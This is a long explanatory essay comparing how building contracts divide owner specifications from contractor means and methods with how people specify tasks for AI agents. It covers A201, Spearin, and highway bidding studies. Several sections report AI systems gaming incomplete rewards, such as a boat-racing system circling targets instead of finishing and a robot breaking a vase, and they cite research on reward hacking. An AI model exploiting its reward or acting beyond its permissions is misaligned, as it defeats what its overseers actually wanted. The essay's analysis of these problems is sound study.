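# How building contracts divide what the owner specifies from what the contractor decides, and what AI task specification can learn

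## The parties and papers of a building project, and the parts of an AI agent's task

In a building contract, an owner pays a contractor to construct something that the contract describes. The description usually specifies details of the finished building, such as where the walls stand, what covers the roof and how strong the concrete must be. It leaves the contractor to choose the crane, the crew and the order in which to build the walls. Lawyers and builders have argued for well over a century about how to divide these decisions and what should happen when the documents leave something out. People who give tasks to AI agents now have to make a similar division. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task with limited supervision, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files.

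### The parties, and one ordinary project

When a town commissions a small branch library, the town is the owner ("employer" in English contracts). Few owners can design a building, so the town hires an architect under one contract and a contractor under another. For a bridge or a pumping station, the designer would be an engineer. The contractor rarely does all the work with its own people, so it signs contracts with subcontractors, such as an electrician and a roofer, who may have subcontractors of their own.

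The architect prepares the documents that the contractor must follow, and during construction visits the site, answers questions and checks the contractor's requests for payment, but does not sign the construction contract. The best-known American terms are A201, the *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), published by the American Institute of Architects (AIA). Under A201, the contract documents create no contractual relationship between contractor and architect, or between owner and subcontractor. The contractor is responsible to the owner for what its subcontractors do. The owner must name, in writing, a representative with authority to bind it, and with a limited exception the architect does not have that authority.

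According to AIA Contract Documents' *List* of its forms, the AIA's standard agreement between owner and architect divides the architect's basic services into five phases: schematic design, design development, construction documents, procurement and construction. For the library, the first phase produces sketches and a rough layout. The second settles the structure, the main materials and the heating and lighting. In the third, the architect turns all this into drawings and written requirements detailed enough for a stranger to price and build from. During procurement, the town advertises the job, contractors study the documents and submit prices, and the town picks a contractor, often the lowest bidder that can show it can do the work.

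The contractor then obtains the building permit and keeps a superintendent on site during construction. When a drawing is unclear, the contractor sends the architect a formal written question, called a request for information (RFI). Before installing certain items, it sends a submittal, which is a drawing, sample or data sheet showing what it proposes to use. Handover comes in two steps. At substantial completion, the town can move its books in and open the building. At final completion, the contractor has dealt with the list of leftover defects and collects the last payment.

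### The contract documents

The contract documents are the papers that together bind owner and contractor. Under A201, they are the agreement, the conditions of the contract, the drawings, the specifications, any addenda issued before signing, other documents listed in the agreement, and modifications made after signing.

The agreement is a short document that names the parties, the price and the dates, and lists the other documents. The general conditions are long and mostly standard from job to job. They cover who must give notice to whom and within how many days, how the owner may change the work, when payment is due, and what the parties do when they disagree. Owners adapt them with supplementary conditions. The drawings show the design, location and dimensions of the work. The specifications are the written requirements for materials, equipment, systems, standards and workmanship. For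 example, a drawing shows where the library's back door goes and how wide it is, and the specifications give its fire rating and the quality of its hinges.

Specifications have a section for each kind of work, and American specifiers usually divide each section into three parts, following a Construction Specifications Institute format. In a section on the library's roof membrane, Part 1, "General", would cover administrative matters such as the warranty and the samples that the roofer must send for review. Part 2, "Products", would describe the membrane itself. Part 3, "Execution", would cover installation, including how dry the deck must be beforehand and how the roofer must test the seams. Some requirements describe the item or procedure in detail (a design specification), while others state only the result it must achieve (a performance specification). The owner's requirements are most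 likely to overlap with the contractor's means and methods (how the contractor carries out the work) in Part 3.

Small jobs use many of the same documents. In January 2026 the Town of Boston, New York, issued *Utility Modifications*, a set of documents for electrical work connected with its holiday lights. The contents page lists an advertisement for bids, a notice to bidders, a bid form, an AIA fixed-price agreement, A201, a sample insurance certificate, prevailing wage rates and statutory requirements.

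Some documents in such a volume are not part of the contract. Under A201, the advertisement, the instructions to bidders and the contractor's own bid are excluded unless the agreement specifically lists them, and the signed contract supersedes all earlier negotiations and promises, written or oral. After signing, only four instruments can alter the contract: an amendment signed by both parties; a change order signed by both parties and the architect; a construction change directive, which lets the owner order a change before the parties have agreed on its price; and the architect's written order for a minor change. The parties should therefore be able to tell which documents make up the contract, even if they disagree about what those documents mean.

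### Who supplies the design

The library follows design-bid-build. The owner supplies a finished design, contractors bid on it, and the winner builds it. According to AIA Contract Documents, its most commonly used family of forms is the one for this method. In design-build, the owner signs one contract with one firm, which both designs and builds. The owner supplies a statement of what it needs, perhaps with a few sketches, and the firm's architects and engineers produce the drawings.

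The AIA's current design-build agreement dates from 2024, when the AIA added a second version for "progressive" design-build. According to the course description for BARBRI's *AIA Contract Documents Developments*, the two differ mainly in contract structure, when the parties negotiate the price, and how closely they collaborate. The progressive version gives the owner a larger part in the design and lets the design evolve.

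Design-build is in one sense the older arrangement. In medieval Europe, a master builder, often a mason by training, commonly both designed a large building and directed its construction. These roles separated slowly. Renaissance architects increasingly worked through drawings and models that others carried out. In the nineteenth century, architects formed professional societies, general contractors began to take on whole buildings for a fixed price, and in 1897 Illinois became the first American state to license architects. The AIA had already produced its Uniform Contract of 1888 with the National Association of Builders. AIA Contract Documents' *History of the Documents Committee* describes it as the first standard building agreement in the United States. A separate set of general conditions, the ancestor of A201, followed in 1911.

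In May 2026 the AIA and the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a large contractors' association, released a joint paper in which they describe the split between design and construction with some regret. *Toward Collaboration's Future* says that architects and contractors once treated the two as a single craft, that history drove a "wedge" between them, and that statutes and fear of risk widened the gap, causing tension, secrecy and duplicated effort. The account is only a few sentences long and introduces a program that both bodies want their members to adopt, so it is better evidence of how the industry feels about the split than of how the split came about.

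Still, the split between design and construction explains a good deal of the paperwork. A master builder could keep much of the design in his head and settle details on site. When the architect and the builder are separate, the architect has to write down what the builder needs to know, and the builder has to be able to price the work from those documents.

### The standard forms and their present status

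Few parties write these terms from scratch. AIA Contract Documents' *Summary* of A201 explains that a project involves a chain of contracts, and that if lawyers drafted each one in isolation, the participants' responsibilities would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The AIA's main owner-contractor agreements, its standard subcontract and its main owner-architect agreements therefore all adopt A201 by reference, which gives every party the same definitions. By the publisher's own count, more than 45,000 companies use its library of more than 300 documents, for over 1.2 million contracts a year (AIA Contract Documents, 2026).

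Not everyone regards the forms as neutral. Kenneth Cobleigh, writing for the AIA, lists among its drafting principles that a risk should go to the party best able to control it or to protect against its cost, and to the owner when nobody can control it. Cobleigh (2019), in *The 2017 AIA Changes*, also describes roundtables with contractors' representatives before the 2017 edition. In its *Commentary on AIA A201*, however, the AGC declines to endorse that edition and complains that the AIA did not invite its input, which had been routine for at least 60 years. The AGC backs a rival family of forms, ConsensusDocs. Its first objection to the AIA edition concerns the contractor's responsibility for unsafe means and methods that the owner has dictated.

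The 2017 edition of A201 is the current one. The AIA revises its core documents about every ten years, and AIA Contract Documents states that the drafting committee is working on an updated suite for release in 2027. Baker Law Group, which has two liaisons to the committee, gave the same target in *Jonathan Berjikian Joins Jeremy S. Baker as liaisons to AIA Contract Documents* (2026) and named A201 among the forms on the ten-year cycle. Under the policy in AIA Contract Documents' *FAQs*, users have 18 months after a replacement appears to finish their work with the earlier version.

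The clauses for United States federal construction are less settled. They belong to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. Part 36 of the FAR sets construction policy, and Part 52 contains the wording of the contract clauses. A 2025 executive order called for reducing the FAR to what statute requires or sound procurement needs. The council that maintains the FAR posted a rewritten Part 36 on July 24, 2025, in *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The rewrite is a "model deviation", text that agencies can adopt in place of the official regulation before it is formally amended. The Defense Department (DoD) has adopted it for its contracts.

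The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages much of the government's civilian property, reports that the new Part 36 has almost 20% fewer clauses and provisions. *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, reports the removal of clause 52.236-1, which required the contractor to do a stated percentage of the work with its own organization. The clauses on changes and inspection, which matter a great deal on site, fall under other parts of the FAR.

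Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with four proposed rules that revise 19 parts of the regulation (Edwards, *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, 2026). Another four followed on September 18, with 31 days for comment (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The date of a federal contract and the agency that signed it now matter more than usual to a contractor. A contract from before the overhaul generally keeps the clauses it was signed with, and most of the reported court decisions interpret that older wording.

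In England the usual counterpart to A201 is the Standard Building Contract of the Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), whose members come from several parts of the industry. On international projects the parties often choose the Red Book of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, which is written for projects where the employer supplies most of the design.

### An AI agent's task in the same terms

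Suppose the library is open and a programmer on the town's staff asks an AI agent to add a page to the library's website where residents can reserve a meeting room. The programmer is in the owner's position, but two other parties have also shaped how the agent will do the work. The company that trained the model has already influenced how it behaves in every task. The business that built the agent product has usually written a system prompt, which is text the model receives before any user's message.

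The instruction may be a single sentence. It takes the place of both the agreement and the drawings, and is usually far less detailed than either. Much of the rest comes from standing files, which are text documents in the project's folder, often with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads them at the start of a session. They hold whatever the programmer would otherwise repeat every time, such as how to run the tests, which software libraries to use, and which folders to leave alone. Like general conditions, they apply to many jobs. The existing website corresponds to the building site. A contractor that signs under A201 represents that it has visited the site and become generally familiar with local conditions, whereas an agent often begins without having seen any of the code and reads it as it works.

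An AI agent's task also has no signing that fixes which documents count. If the programmer mentioned ten messages ago that residents might one day pay for rooms online, that remark may still be in the text the model is working from, alongside the actual request. No rule comparable to A201's on earlier negotiations excludes it.

An agent's tools determine what it can do, such as read and edit files, run commands, search the web, and send email. Its permissions determine which of those things it may do without asking. The programmer might let it edit files freely but require approval before it publishes the site or accesses the reservations database. Unlike a contractor, which normally brings its own labor and equipment, an agent gets its tools from the product's maker and the user. Their choice of tools therefore also limits what the agent can do, but only roughly, because an agent with a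 command line and a stored password can do many things that nobody thought to allow or forbid.

Within those limits, the agent chooses which files to open, what order to work in, what code to write, how to test it and when to stop. Some products also let it pass pieces of the job to other agents, much as a contractor uses subcontractors. These choices correspond fairly well to means and methods. But unless it stops to ask, the agent also has to decide whether residents must log in, how long a reservation can last, and what happens when two people want the same room at the same hour. For the library building, the architect would have settled such questions with the town and put the answers on the drawings before any contractor saw them. A one-sentence request to an agent is closer to a design-build project in which the owner has written down hardly any criteria.

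## Why building contracts and instructions are always incomplete

A one-sentence request for a reservations page and the library's drawings and specifications both leave many details undecided. *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2008) gives a building contractor's example of an architect who calls for door handles but forgets to specify the model or color. Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do, and who pays what, in every circumstance that could matter. No real building contract comes close to this. An architect could close some of the gaps by working longer, so the practical question is how many are worth closing in advance.

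### Fixed price or cost-plus

Under a fixed-price contract, the owner pays the contractor an agreed sum, whatever the work costs the contractor. Under a cost-plus contract, the owner reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models the choice between them, starting from facts about private construction. In the model, the owner first decides how much to spend on design, and more design makes it less likely that the plans will need changing during construction.

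Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to economize. But changing the plans is expensive, because the parties must agree on a new price. Only the contractor knows what the change costs, so some of the change's value is lost in the bargaining. Under a cost-plus contract, the contractor has little reason to economize, but the owner can change the plans without renegotiating the whole contract.

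Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus is the better choice for more complex projects. A thorough design for a plain storage shed costs little and leaves little to renegotiate. For repairs to an old courthouse whose walls nobody has opened, a thorough design would cost a great deal and still miss things. In their working-paper version, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) also find that buyers do better to make more complex products themselves.

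Complexity also affects how an owner should choose a contractor. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines private building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000, and suggests that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and bidders are few. An auction can also prevent the owner from using the contractor's expertise during design.

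### Deciding who will decide

Chakravarty and MacLeod apply the same idea to the AIA forms. In their model, the owner spends an amount d on planning a component, say the library's main staircase, and ρ(d) is the probability that the owner still wants the staircase as drawn once construction is under way. Without any planning, ρ(0) = ½. Each further dollar of planning raises ρ by less than the dollar before, and ρ approaches 1 without reaching it.

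Bidders can see how well the owner has planned before they name a price. The winner then looks for cheaper ways to build, and this work saves more money when the plans are good, because a cheaper way to build a staircase is of little use if the owner will probably move it. Bidders therefore offer lower prices when the plans are good, which gives the owner a reason to pay for good plans.

Planning cannot account for components that nobody has thought of. The Northridge earthquake struck while the Getty Museum was under construction in Los Angeles, and the builders learned that they had to change the structure substantially. Earthquakes are common in Los Angeles, so this one was foreseeable. But the builders had not known in detail what an earthquake would do to that structure, and finding out beforehand would have been expensive.

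Chakravarty and MacLeod conclude that the AIA forms work by allocating authority over later events, so the parties do not have to list them all. Who should have the authority depends on who has more at stake. Let Δu be what the owner gains by getting the version it prefers, and Δc the amount by which the cost of building as drawn may differ from the average.

If Δu is at least as large as Δc, the owner should decide, for example, on paint colors or the position of an outlet. A201 allows such minor changes at no extra charge, and bidders account for them in their prices. If Δc is larger, the contractor should decide, as it does under A201 for construction methods. The owner may also order an addition that nobody foresaw, but it must pay what the work costs, so it has no reason to order anything worth less than that. Because the rules for change orders set who may order an addition and how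 it is priced, the town does not have to predict that it will one day want a bicycle shelter beside the library.

Chakravarty and MacLeod's claim that the forms are an efficient solution is harder to accept than the point about authority. They assume that the owner can verify the contractor's costs, because the forms require the contractor to keep records. Bajari and Tadelis assume that the owner cannot, and in their model changes remain expensive. Chakravarty and MacLeod also designed their model to explain existing clauses in the 1997 edition of A201, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They predict that home-improvement jobs without an architect should draw higher bids than similar jobs with one, but they do not test this.

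### How much planning pays: an illustrative example

The numbers here are invented, but the calculation is a simplified version of Chakravarty and MacLeod's, with the contractor's cost-saving effort left out. Suppose that ρ(d) = 1 − ½e^(−d), which has the properties they require, and that a change to the design costs K = 10 in the same units as planning. The owner's total expected cost is the planning plus the chance of a change times its cost:

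d + 10 × ½e^(−d) = d + 5e^(−d)

| Planning (d) | Chance of a change | Expected cost of changes | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 18.4% | 1.84 | 2.84 |
| 1.61 | 10% | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 5.03 |

A little more planning is worthwhile as long as it saves more than it costs. The saving per unit is 5e^(−d), which falls to 1 at d = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. One change in ten remains at that point, and planning it away would cost more than it saves. An owner who plans to d = 5 gets a nearly perfect design but spends slightly more in total than an owner who does not plan at all.

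For other values of K above 2, the best amount of planning is ln(K/2), which leaves a 1/K chance of a change. If a change costs 100, for example, the owner should plan until the chance of a change is 1 in 100. If K is 2 or less, the owner should not plan at all, because even the first unit of planning costs at least as much as it saves.

The harder a mistake is to correct, the more detail the instructions should give. The library's architect should specify the foundations carefully, because they would be expensive to move, but can leave the wall colors until the walls are up. The same applies to a programmer who asks an agent for a reservations page. Describing the heading's shade of blue beforehand is hardly worth the trouble, since a second instruction can fix it in a minute. But the programmer should be explicit about emailing every cardholder or deleting a table of reservations, because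 the email cannot be recalled and the table may be gone for good.

The cost of correction in this rule includes any losses before somebody notices the error, so a small mistake in how the page handles double bookings could cost more than an ugly heading. The rule also assumes that somebody can foresee what will come up. When nobody can, longer instructions help very little, and the owner does better to settle who must approve what.

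### What changes cost on California highways

Caltrans, California's transportation department, buys roadwork through unit-price auctions. Its engineers list the items a job needs, such as tons of asphalt and square yards of sidewalk, and estimate a quantity for each. Contractors bid a price per unit for each item, and the lowest total, calculated from the estimated quantities, normally wins. The final payment depends largely on the quantities the job uses, which almost never match the estimates.

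*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates adaptation costs from the department's paving contracts. These are the costs of a change beyond the direct cost of the new work, such as the effort of rescheduling crews and suppliers, haggling and legal disputes. The data include every bidder's unit prices, the quantities finally installed and the payments for changes. They cover 1999 to 2005, according to *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a tutorial that reproduces the study.

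The economists inferred the costs from the bids. If contractors expect changes to bring them an extra dollar of profit, competition should push their bids down by a dollar. In an earlier version of the paper, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) report that bids instead rose by about two dollars for each dollar contractors were later paid for certain changes. Contractors apparently expected those changes to cost them more than they would be paid for them.

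Harder jobs might attract both higher bids and more changes. To check this, the economists used the identity of the Caltrans engineer assigned to each job, since individual engineers have discretion over payments for changes. They still found large adaptation costs. They also fitted a model of the auction that separates these costs from ordinary profit margins. In the published version, adaptation costs account for 7.5–14% of the winning bid, far more than the markups from private information and market power.

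Experienced contractors add adaptation costs to their bids, so an owner who looked only at overruns would not see this expense. According to Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006), the first working-paper version, the final payment averaged 4.8% more than the winning bid, although it was sometimes over 50% more.

The same version also describes Boston's "Big Dig" highway project, where 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts led to $1.6 billion in overruns. The original maps left out a sports arena and showed open ground for utility lines.

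### Bidders who profit from the gaps

A contractor that spots an error in the estimated quantities can also profit from it. In a worked example in the 2007 paper, a job calls for 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, and a contractor would ordinarily bid $25 a ton for the asphalt and $9 a square yard for the sidewalk. It expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk, so it bids $26.60 and $5 instead. Its total bid and chance of winning stay the same, but its expected payment rises by $20,000. Caltrans has some protection, because it may reject a badly unbalanced bid and can renegotiate a unit price when the actual quantity exceeds the estimate by more than 25%.

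In *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016) looked for this behavior in Vermont, using records of 312 state projects auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009. The records included 846 bids and more than 50,000 itemized prices. Change orders followed on 82% of the projects.

The California study assumed that bidders correctly anticipate the final quantities. Jung and colleagues assumed only that bidders know how often each item's quantity has changed in the past. That frequency varies a good deal between items. The quantity of one kind of asphalt pavement increased in 29% of the jobs that included it, but the quantity of one common steel guardrail never did. Among comparable road projects, markups were 3–4% higher where quantities later increased. Markups on the individual items likely to increase were 7–9% higher. Bidders lowered their markups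 on other items, which kept their totals competitive. The published version, Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2019), reports the same pattern.

The Vermont economists did not find that costs rose disproportionately on projects with changes, which is hard to reconcile with the California estimates. But their result rules out only adaptation costs large enough to show up in a project's total, and they studied fairly uniform road jobs, where changes may cause less disruption. It therefore remains unclear how much of the expense is waste and how much is profit. In either case, experienced bidders look for errors and omissions in the documents, and the public pays the resulting expense.

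### A reward function as an incomplete contract

AI developers face a similar problem when they reward a system by a measure that leaves something out. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, and training pushes the system toward behavior that scores well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score by circling the targets and never finished the race.

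*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that failures of specification are routine and largely unavoidable, because a reward function is an incomplete contract. Contracts and reward functions are most alike in why they leave things out. Neither lawyers nor engineers can think of every circumstance, and both stop when further effort would cost too much. Contracts omit things that a court could not verify, much as reward functions omit things that no known method can teach. Lawyers and engineers may also leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to revise the terms once they know more.

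Economists have shown that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what is hard to measure, which is an argument against paying teachers by their students' test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to self-driving cars. Courtesy to other drivers is harder to reward than speed, so a designer may have to weaken the reward for speed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that a contract relies on the law and custom around it. They borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later places a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because it earns nothing for avoiding it. A human mover whose contract pays only per box will walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to the mover's contract, and a mover who breaks the vase expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.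 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can work out how a community would judge an action, since the vase is sacred in some places and nobody cares about it in an emergency.

The parallel is looser for motives. A contractor has its own interests and needs payment to serve the owner's, while an AI system's goal is, in principle, whatever its designer chose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted. They concede that designers do not bargain with machines over rewards as parties to a contract do, and that damages and lost reputation seem hard to apply to a machine. As a substitute for guilt, they suggest that the system count it as a loss when it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

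When a contract doesn't address something, the parties or a judge can ask what it should be taken to mean. A reward function leaves no such gap to interpret, because it gives every outcome a number, and the broken vase gets a zero. A written instruction to an AI agent is more like a contract, since the agent has to interpret the words and can notice that something is missing. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people avoid breaking things, so it can often supply the implied term that the 2018 robot lacked. Researchers have since measured how often users' instructions omit requirements.

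Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice carried out. The programmer at the library has formal authority over everything the agent does, but if only the agent has read the code, it holds much of the real authority.

### What later work made of the parallel

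*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, extends the argument to language models. It looks to three sources for ways to cope with incompleteness: social norms, economic methods for balancing the preferences of different groups, and contract-like devices such as a written set of principles against which a model criticizes its own answers. It also warns against taking the contract metaphor too literally, because treating alignment as just a contract to be completed makes it easy to overlook who gets to write the terms. It argues that the people affected should have a part in writing them.

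Two 2026 papers try to formalize the idea mathematically. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and offers an implementable version, in which the designer chooses a reward while anticipating how the model will respond to it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* combines the theory of incomplete contracts with the result about measurable tasks to explain why systems exploit their rewards.

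*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes governing AI agents through actual contracts, so that nothing depends on an agent's benevolence. Those contracts would have gaps too, and contract lawyers disagree about how to fill gaps and even about what counts as one. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) points out that leaving an event out of a contract can be efficient drafting, because the parties may know that the law already supplies a term. Some scholars doubt that courts can fill gaps accurately enough to make it worthwhile. The outside norms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield rely on are therefore less settled than the example of the vase suggests.

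*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which applies to the proposed substitute for guilt. A reward can teach a norm only by penalizing violations, and a model can weigh the penalty against the gain, just as a contractor may decide that blocking the sidewalk is worth the fine. Such training therefore cannot remove an action from the model's options. The paper instead proposes enforcing norms outside the training reward, by means the model cannot alter, as a locked gate keeps a contractor out regardless of what it would pay.

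## Specifying a result or a method, and who answers if it fails

The library's architect can specify a particular roof for the contractor to install, or require a roof that keeps the rain out and let the contractor choose which kind. If the roof leaks, the wording of the specifications largely determines who pays for the repair.

### One roof, specified four ways

Specifiers generally use four methods: description, performance, reference to a standard, and naming a product. The requirements and the product in this table are invented.

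| Method | Requirement for the library's roof | What the contractor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Cover the roof with EPDM rubber sheet 60 mils (1.5 mm) thick, glued down over its whole area, with seams overlapped at least 3 inches and taped. | Whose sheet to buy, and how to organize the work |
| Performance | The roof shall admit no water for 20 years and shall withstand a wind uplift of 60 pounds per square foot. | The material, its thickness, the seams and the fastening |
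| Reference to a standard | The roof membrane shall comply with ASTM D4637. | Which complying sheet to buy, and anything the standard doesn't cover |
| Named product | Install Drumlin 60 roof membrane. | Little except how to organize the work |

ASTM International publishes technical standards, and D4637 is its standard for EPDM roofing sheet. Citing it saves the architect several pages of writing, but the architect also adopts a committee's decisions, including any mistakes.

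The methods differ in how easily somebody can check the work. An inspector can measure the thickness of a rubber sheet on the day it arrives. A laboratory can test a sample for wind uplift, but nobody can confirm at handover that a roof will stay dry for 20 years. However, a performance requirement lets a roofer offer a cheaper or better system that the architect hadn't considered. Naming a product rules that out unless the owner agrees to a substitute. Most roofing specifications combine several methods, and many of the legal difficulties arise from that combination.

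### Who controls the means and methods

Even the most detailed description of the roof doesn't cover scaffolding or where to put the crane. Section 3.3.1 of A201 makes the contractor solely responsible for construction means, methods, techniques, sequences and procedures, and gives it control over them (quoted in full in O'Beirne, *Specifying Practices*, 2025). In its commentary on the previous edition, the AIA (2007) explains that the contractor has the expertise and has based its price on a particular process and sequence.

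The documents sometimes dictate a method anyway. Suppose the library's specifications require the roofers to begin at the edge above the street, and the contractor thinks this is dangerous. Under the 2017 clause, the contractor must evaluate the method's safety and is responsible for that safety. If the method may be unsafe, the contractor must promptly notify the owner and the architect and propose an alternative. The architect then considers only whether the finished building would still match the design intent. Unless the architect objects, the contractor uses its alternative.

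Under the 2007 edition, by contrast, a contractor in the same disagreement had to give written notice and stop that part of the work until the architect sent written instructions. If the architect said to proceed as specified, the owner alone was responsible for any loss that arose solely from the required method. The 2007 edition also gave the contractor control over methods except where the documents gave specific instructions. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *2017 AIA Contract Documents Update* reports that the new edition deleted that exception. Another firm's summary, Miller Canfield's *New AIA Construction Contracts Part II*, interprets the new clause as neither requiring nor allowing the contractor to stop.

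The 2017 clause doesn't provide for what happens if the architect objects. It also no longer includes the sentence that moved the loss to the owner, so a contractor could remain responsible for the safety of a method it had warned against. The AGC's objection to this clause therefore has some basis.

Architects also stay away from methods because an injured worker could sue them. Under the AIA's standard owner-architect agreement, as quoted in Schwabe's *Review of Design Professional Liability for Construction Site Safety*, the architect neither controls nor is responsible for construction methods or safety precautions. According to the AIA's *Site safety* (2025), a guide contributed by the firm Victor O. Schinnerer & Company, a design firm may be held responsible for an accident if its contract gives it supervision and control of the work. Courts also look at conduct, so an architect who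 constantly helps run the site may take on responsibility that the contract disclaims.

The disclaimer helped protect an engineer in a Louisiana case. *Court Holds Engineer Owes No Duty to Construction Worker to Ensure Safety* (Betancourth, 2023) describes how a vault collapsed during demolition at a New Orleans community center under renovation, allegedly injuring a subcontractor's employee. The architect's plans required the contractor to remove the vault completely but left the method to the contractor. The employee sued the engineer, among others, for failing to design supports and supervise the demolition. The appeals court ruled for the engineer, partly because the contracts used A201's wording on methods and safety, and partly because the vault was outside the engineer's scope of work.

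Owners who write their own contracts often weaken this protection. O'Beirne collects examples from public owners. One contract requires as many workers as the engineer considers sufficient, and another lets the owner have "troublesome men" discharged. Courts often find that a contractual right brings a duty, so an owner with the right to judge every worker's competence may have to exercise it, and a contractor may argue that it relied on the owner's judgment. O'Beirne concedes that virtually every specification section dictates some method, but he advises doing so only where the method is likely to affect the quality of the finished work, as it can with deep foundations.

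One drawback of this arrangement is that it gives architects a reason not to look too closely at how the contractor works. The AIA tries to counter this in its guide, which advises architects who notice a hazard to report it in writing, and to act at once if the danger is imminent. According to the guide, courts routinely decline to treat a reasonable intervention of this kind as taking over responsibility for site safety.

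### The sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

The methods clause doesn't determine who pays if the contractor installs the roof exactly as drawn and it leaks. In the United States, the starting point for that question is *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a Supreme Court case about a sewer.

Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800, following plans and specifications the government had prepared. A 6-foot brick sewer crossed the site, and he had to relocate a section of it before starting on the dock. The government prescribed the dimensions, material and location of the new section. Spearin built it as prescribed, and the government accepted it.

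About a year later, a sudden downpour coincided with a high tide. Water backed up into the sewer, the pressure broke the new section in several places, and the excavation for the dock flooded. An investigation found that a dam, 5 to 5½ feet high, inside a larger connecting sewer had been diverting most of the water into this one. The dam was not on the city's plan or the government's drawings, and the officials in charge of the project had not known about it. They had known that the sewers on this low ground sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

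Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for future damage. The government insisted that the problem was his. After fifteen months of investigation and correspondence, the Secretary of the Navy annulled the contract. Other contractors later finished the dock to different plans, and the government rebuilt the sewer in a different size, shape and material.

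Justice Louis Brandeis began his opinion with a rule that favored the government. Someone who agrees to do something possible for a fixed sum gets no extra money if unforeseen difficulties arise. For example, a builder ordinarily bears the risk that the soil will sink. But a contractor who must follow the owner's plans and specifications is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. By prescribing the sewer's character, dimensions and location, the government had implicitly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Without those requirements, Brandeis noted, Spearin might have borne the risk that the existing sewers would prove inadequate.

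The government pointed to clauses that required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until final acceptance. The Court held that these general clauses did not override the warranty. Spearin had to report discrepancies he found in the plans, but he did not have to judge whether the design would serve its purpose. His duty to examine the site did not require him to research the history of the neighborhood's drains.

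The Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 for Spearin. He had spent $210,939.18 and received $129,758.32, and the judgment covered that shortfall plus the $60,000 profit he would have made. The government had refused responsibility for a sewer that it could have restored for less than $4,000.

A contractor that relies on *Spearin* must prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the failure, as Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Spearin Doctrine Can Apply in Design-Build Context* explains. Often the design and the workmanship are both at fault. Loulakis and McLaughlin's legal column for civil engineers describes a 2020 Supreme Court of Washington decision that approved dividing the damages in proportion in such cases.

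### How courts tell a design specification from a performance specification

*Spearin*'s warranty covers only what the owner designed. Federal courts apply it to design specifications, which permit no deviation, but not to performance specifications. A key factor in telling the two apart is how much discretion the contractor has.

Mixed specifications are common. The National Academies' *Strategies for Implementing Performance Specifications* uses the example of concrete piles for a bridge. A pure performance specification might require the contractor to drive the piles at least 55 feet below a reference level, so that each can bear 650 tons. A mixed one might also prescribe the hammer, limit the stress on the piles, and forbid jetting, which loosens the ground with water before the piles are driven. Suppose the piles start to crack well before they reach the required depth, and everyone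 agrees that jetting is the solution. According to the guide, the contractor would probably recover the extra cost because the owner had forbidden the method that works, even if the owner argues that it asked only for a depth and a strength.

Owners have tried to avoid this responsibility by calling their designs discretionary, or "for guidance purposes only". Courts and federal contract boards have mostly rejected this argument. In one case from the same guide, the Army's drawings showed a hangar door that lifted from three points, and a note required the contractor to verify the details before bidding and include the cost of any changes. Three points were too few. The board noted that bidders needed the architect's permission to change the plans, which they would not have needed if they had been free to choose the number of points. It held that the three points were a design specification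 and that the Army was responsible for it.

Two decisions from 2025 apply these ideas to design-build contracts. In *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered a dispute over a utilities plant for the headquarters of the Department of Homeland Security. The owner had supplied a design that was about 30% complete and described it as conceptual and preliminary. One drawing required the contractor to match the existing building's foundations, which were 18 inches thick. The owner had also provided consultants' calculations that called for 24 inches. Balfour Beatty finally had to build a slab between 43 and 53 inches thick.

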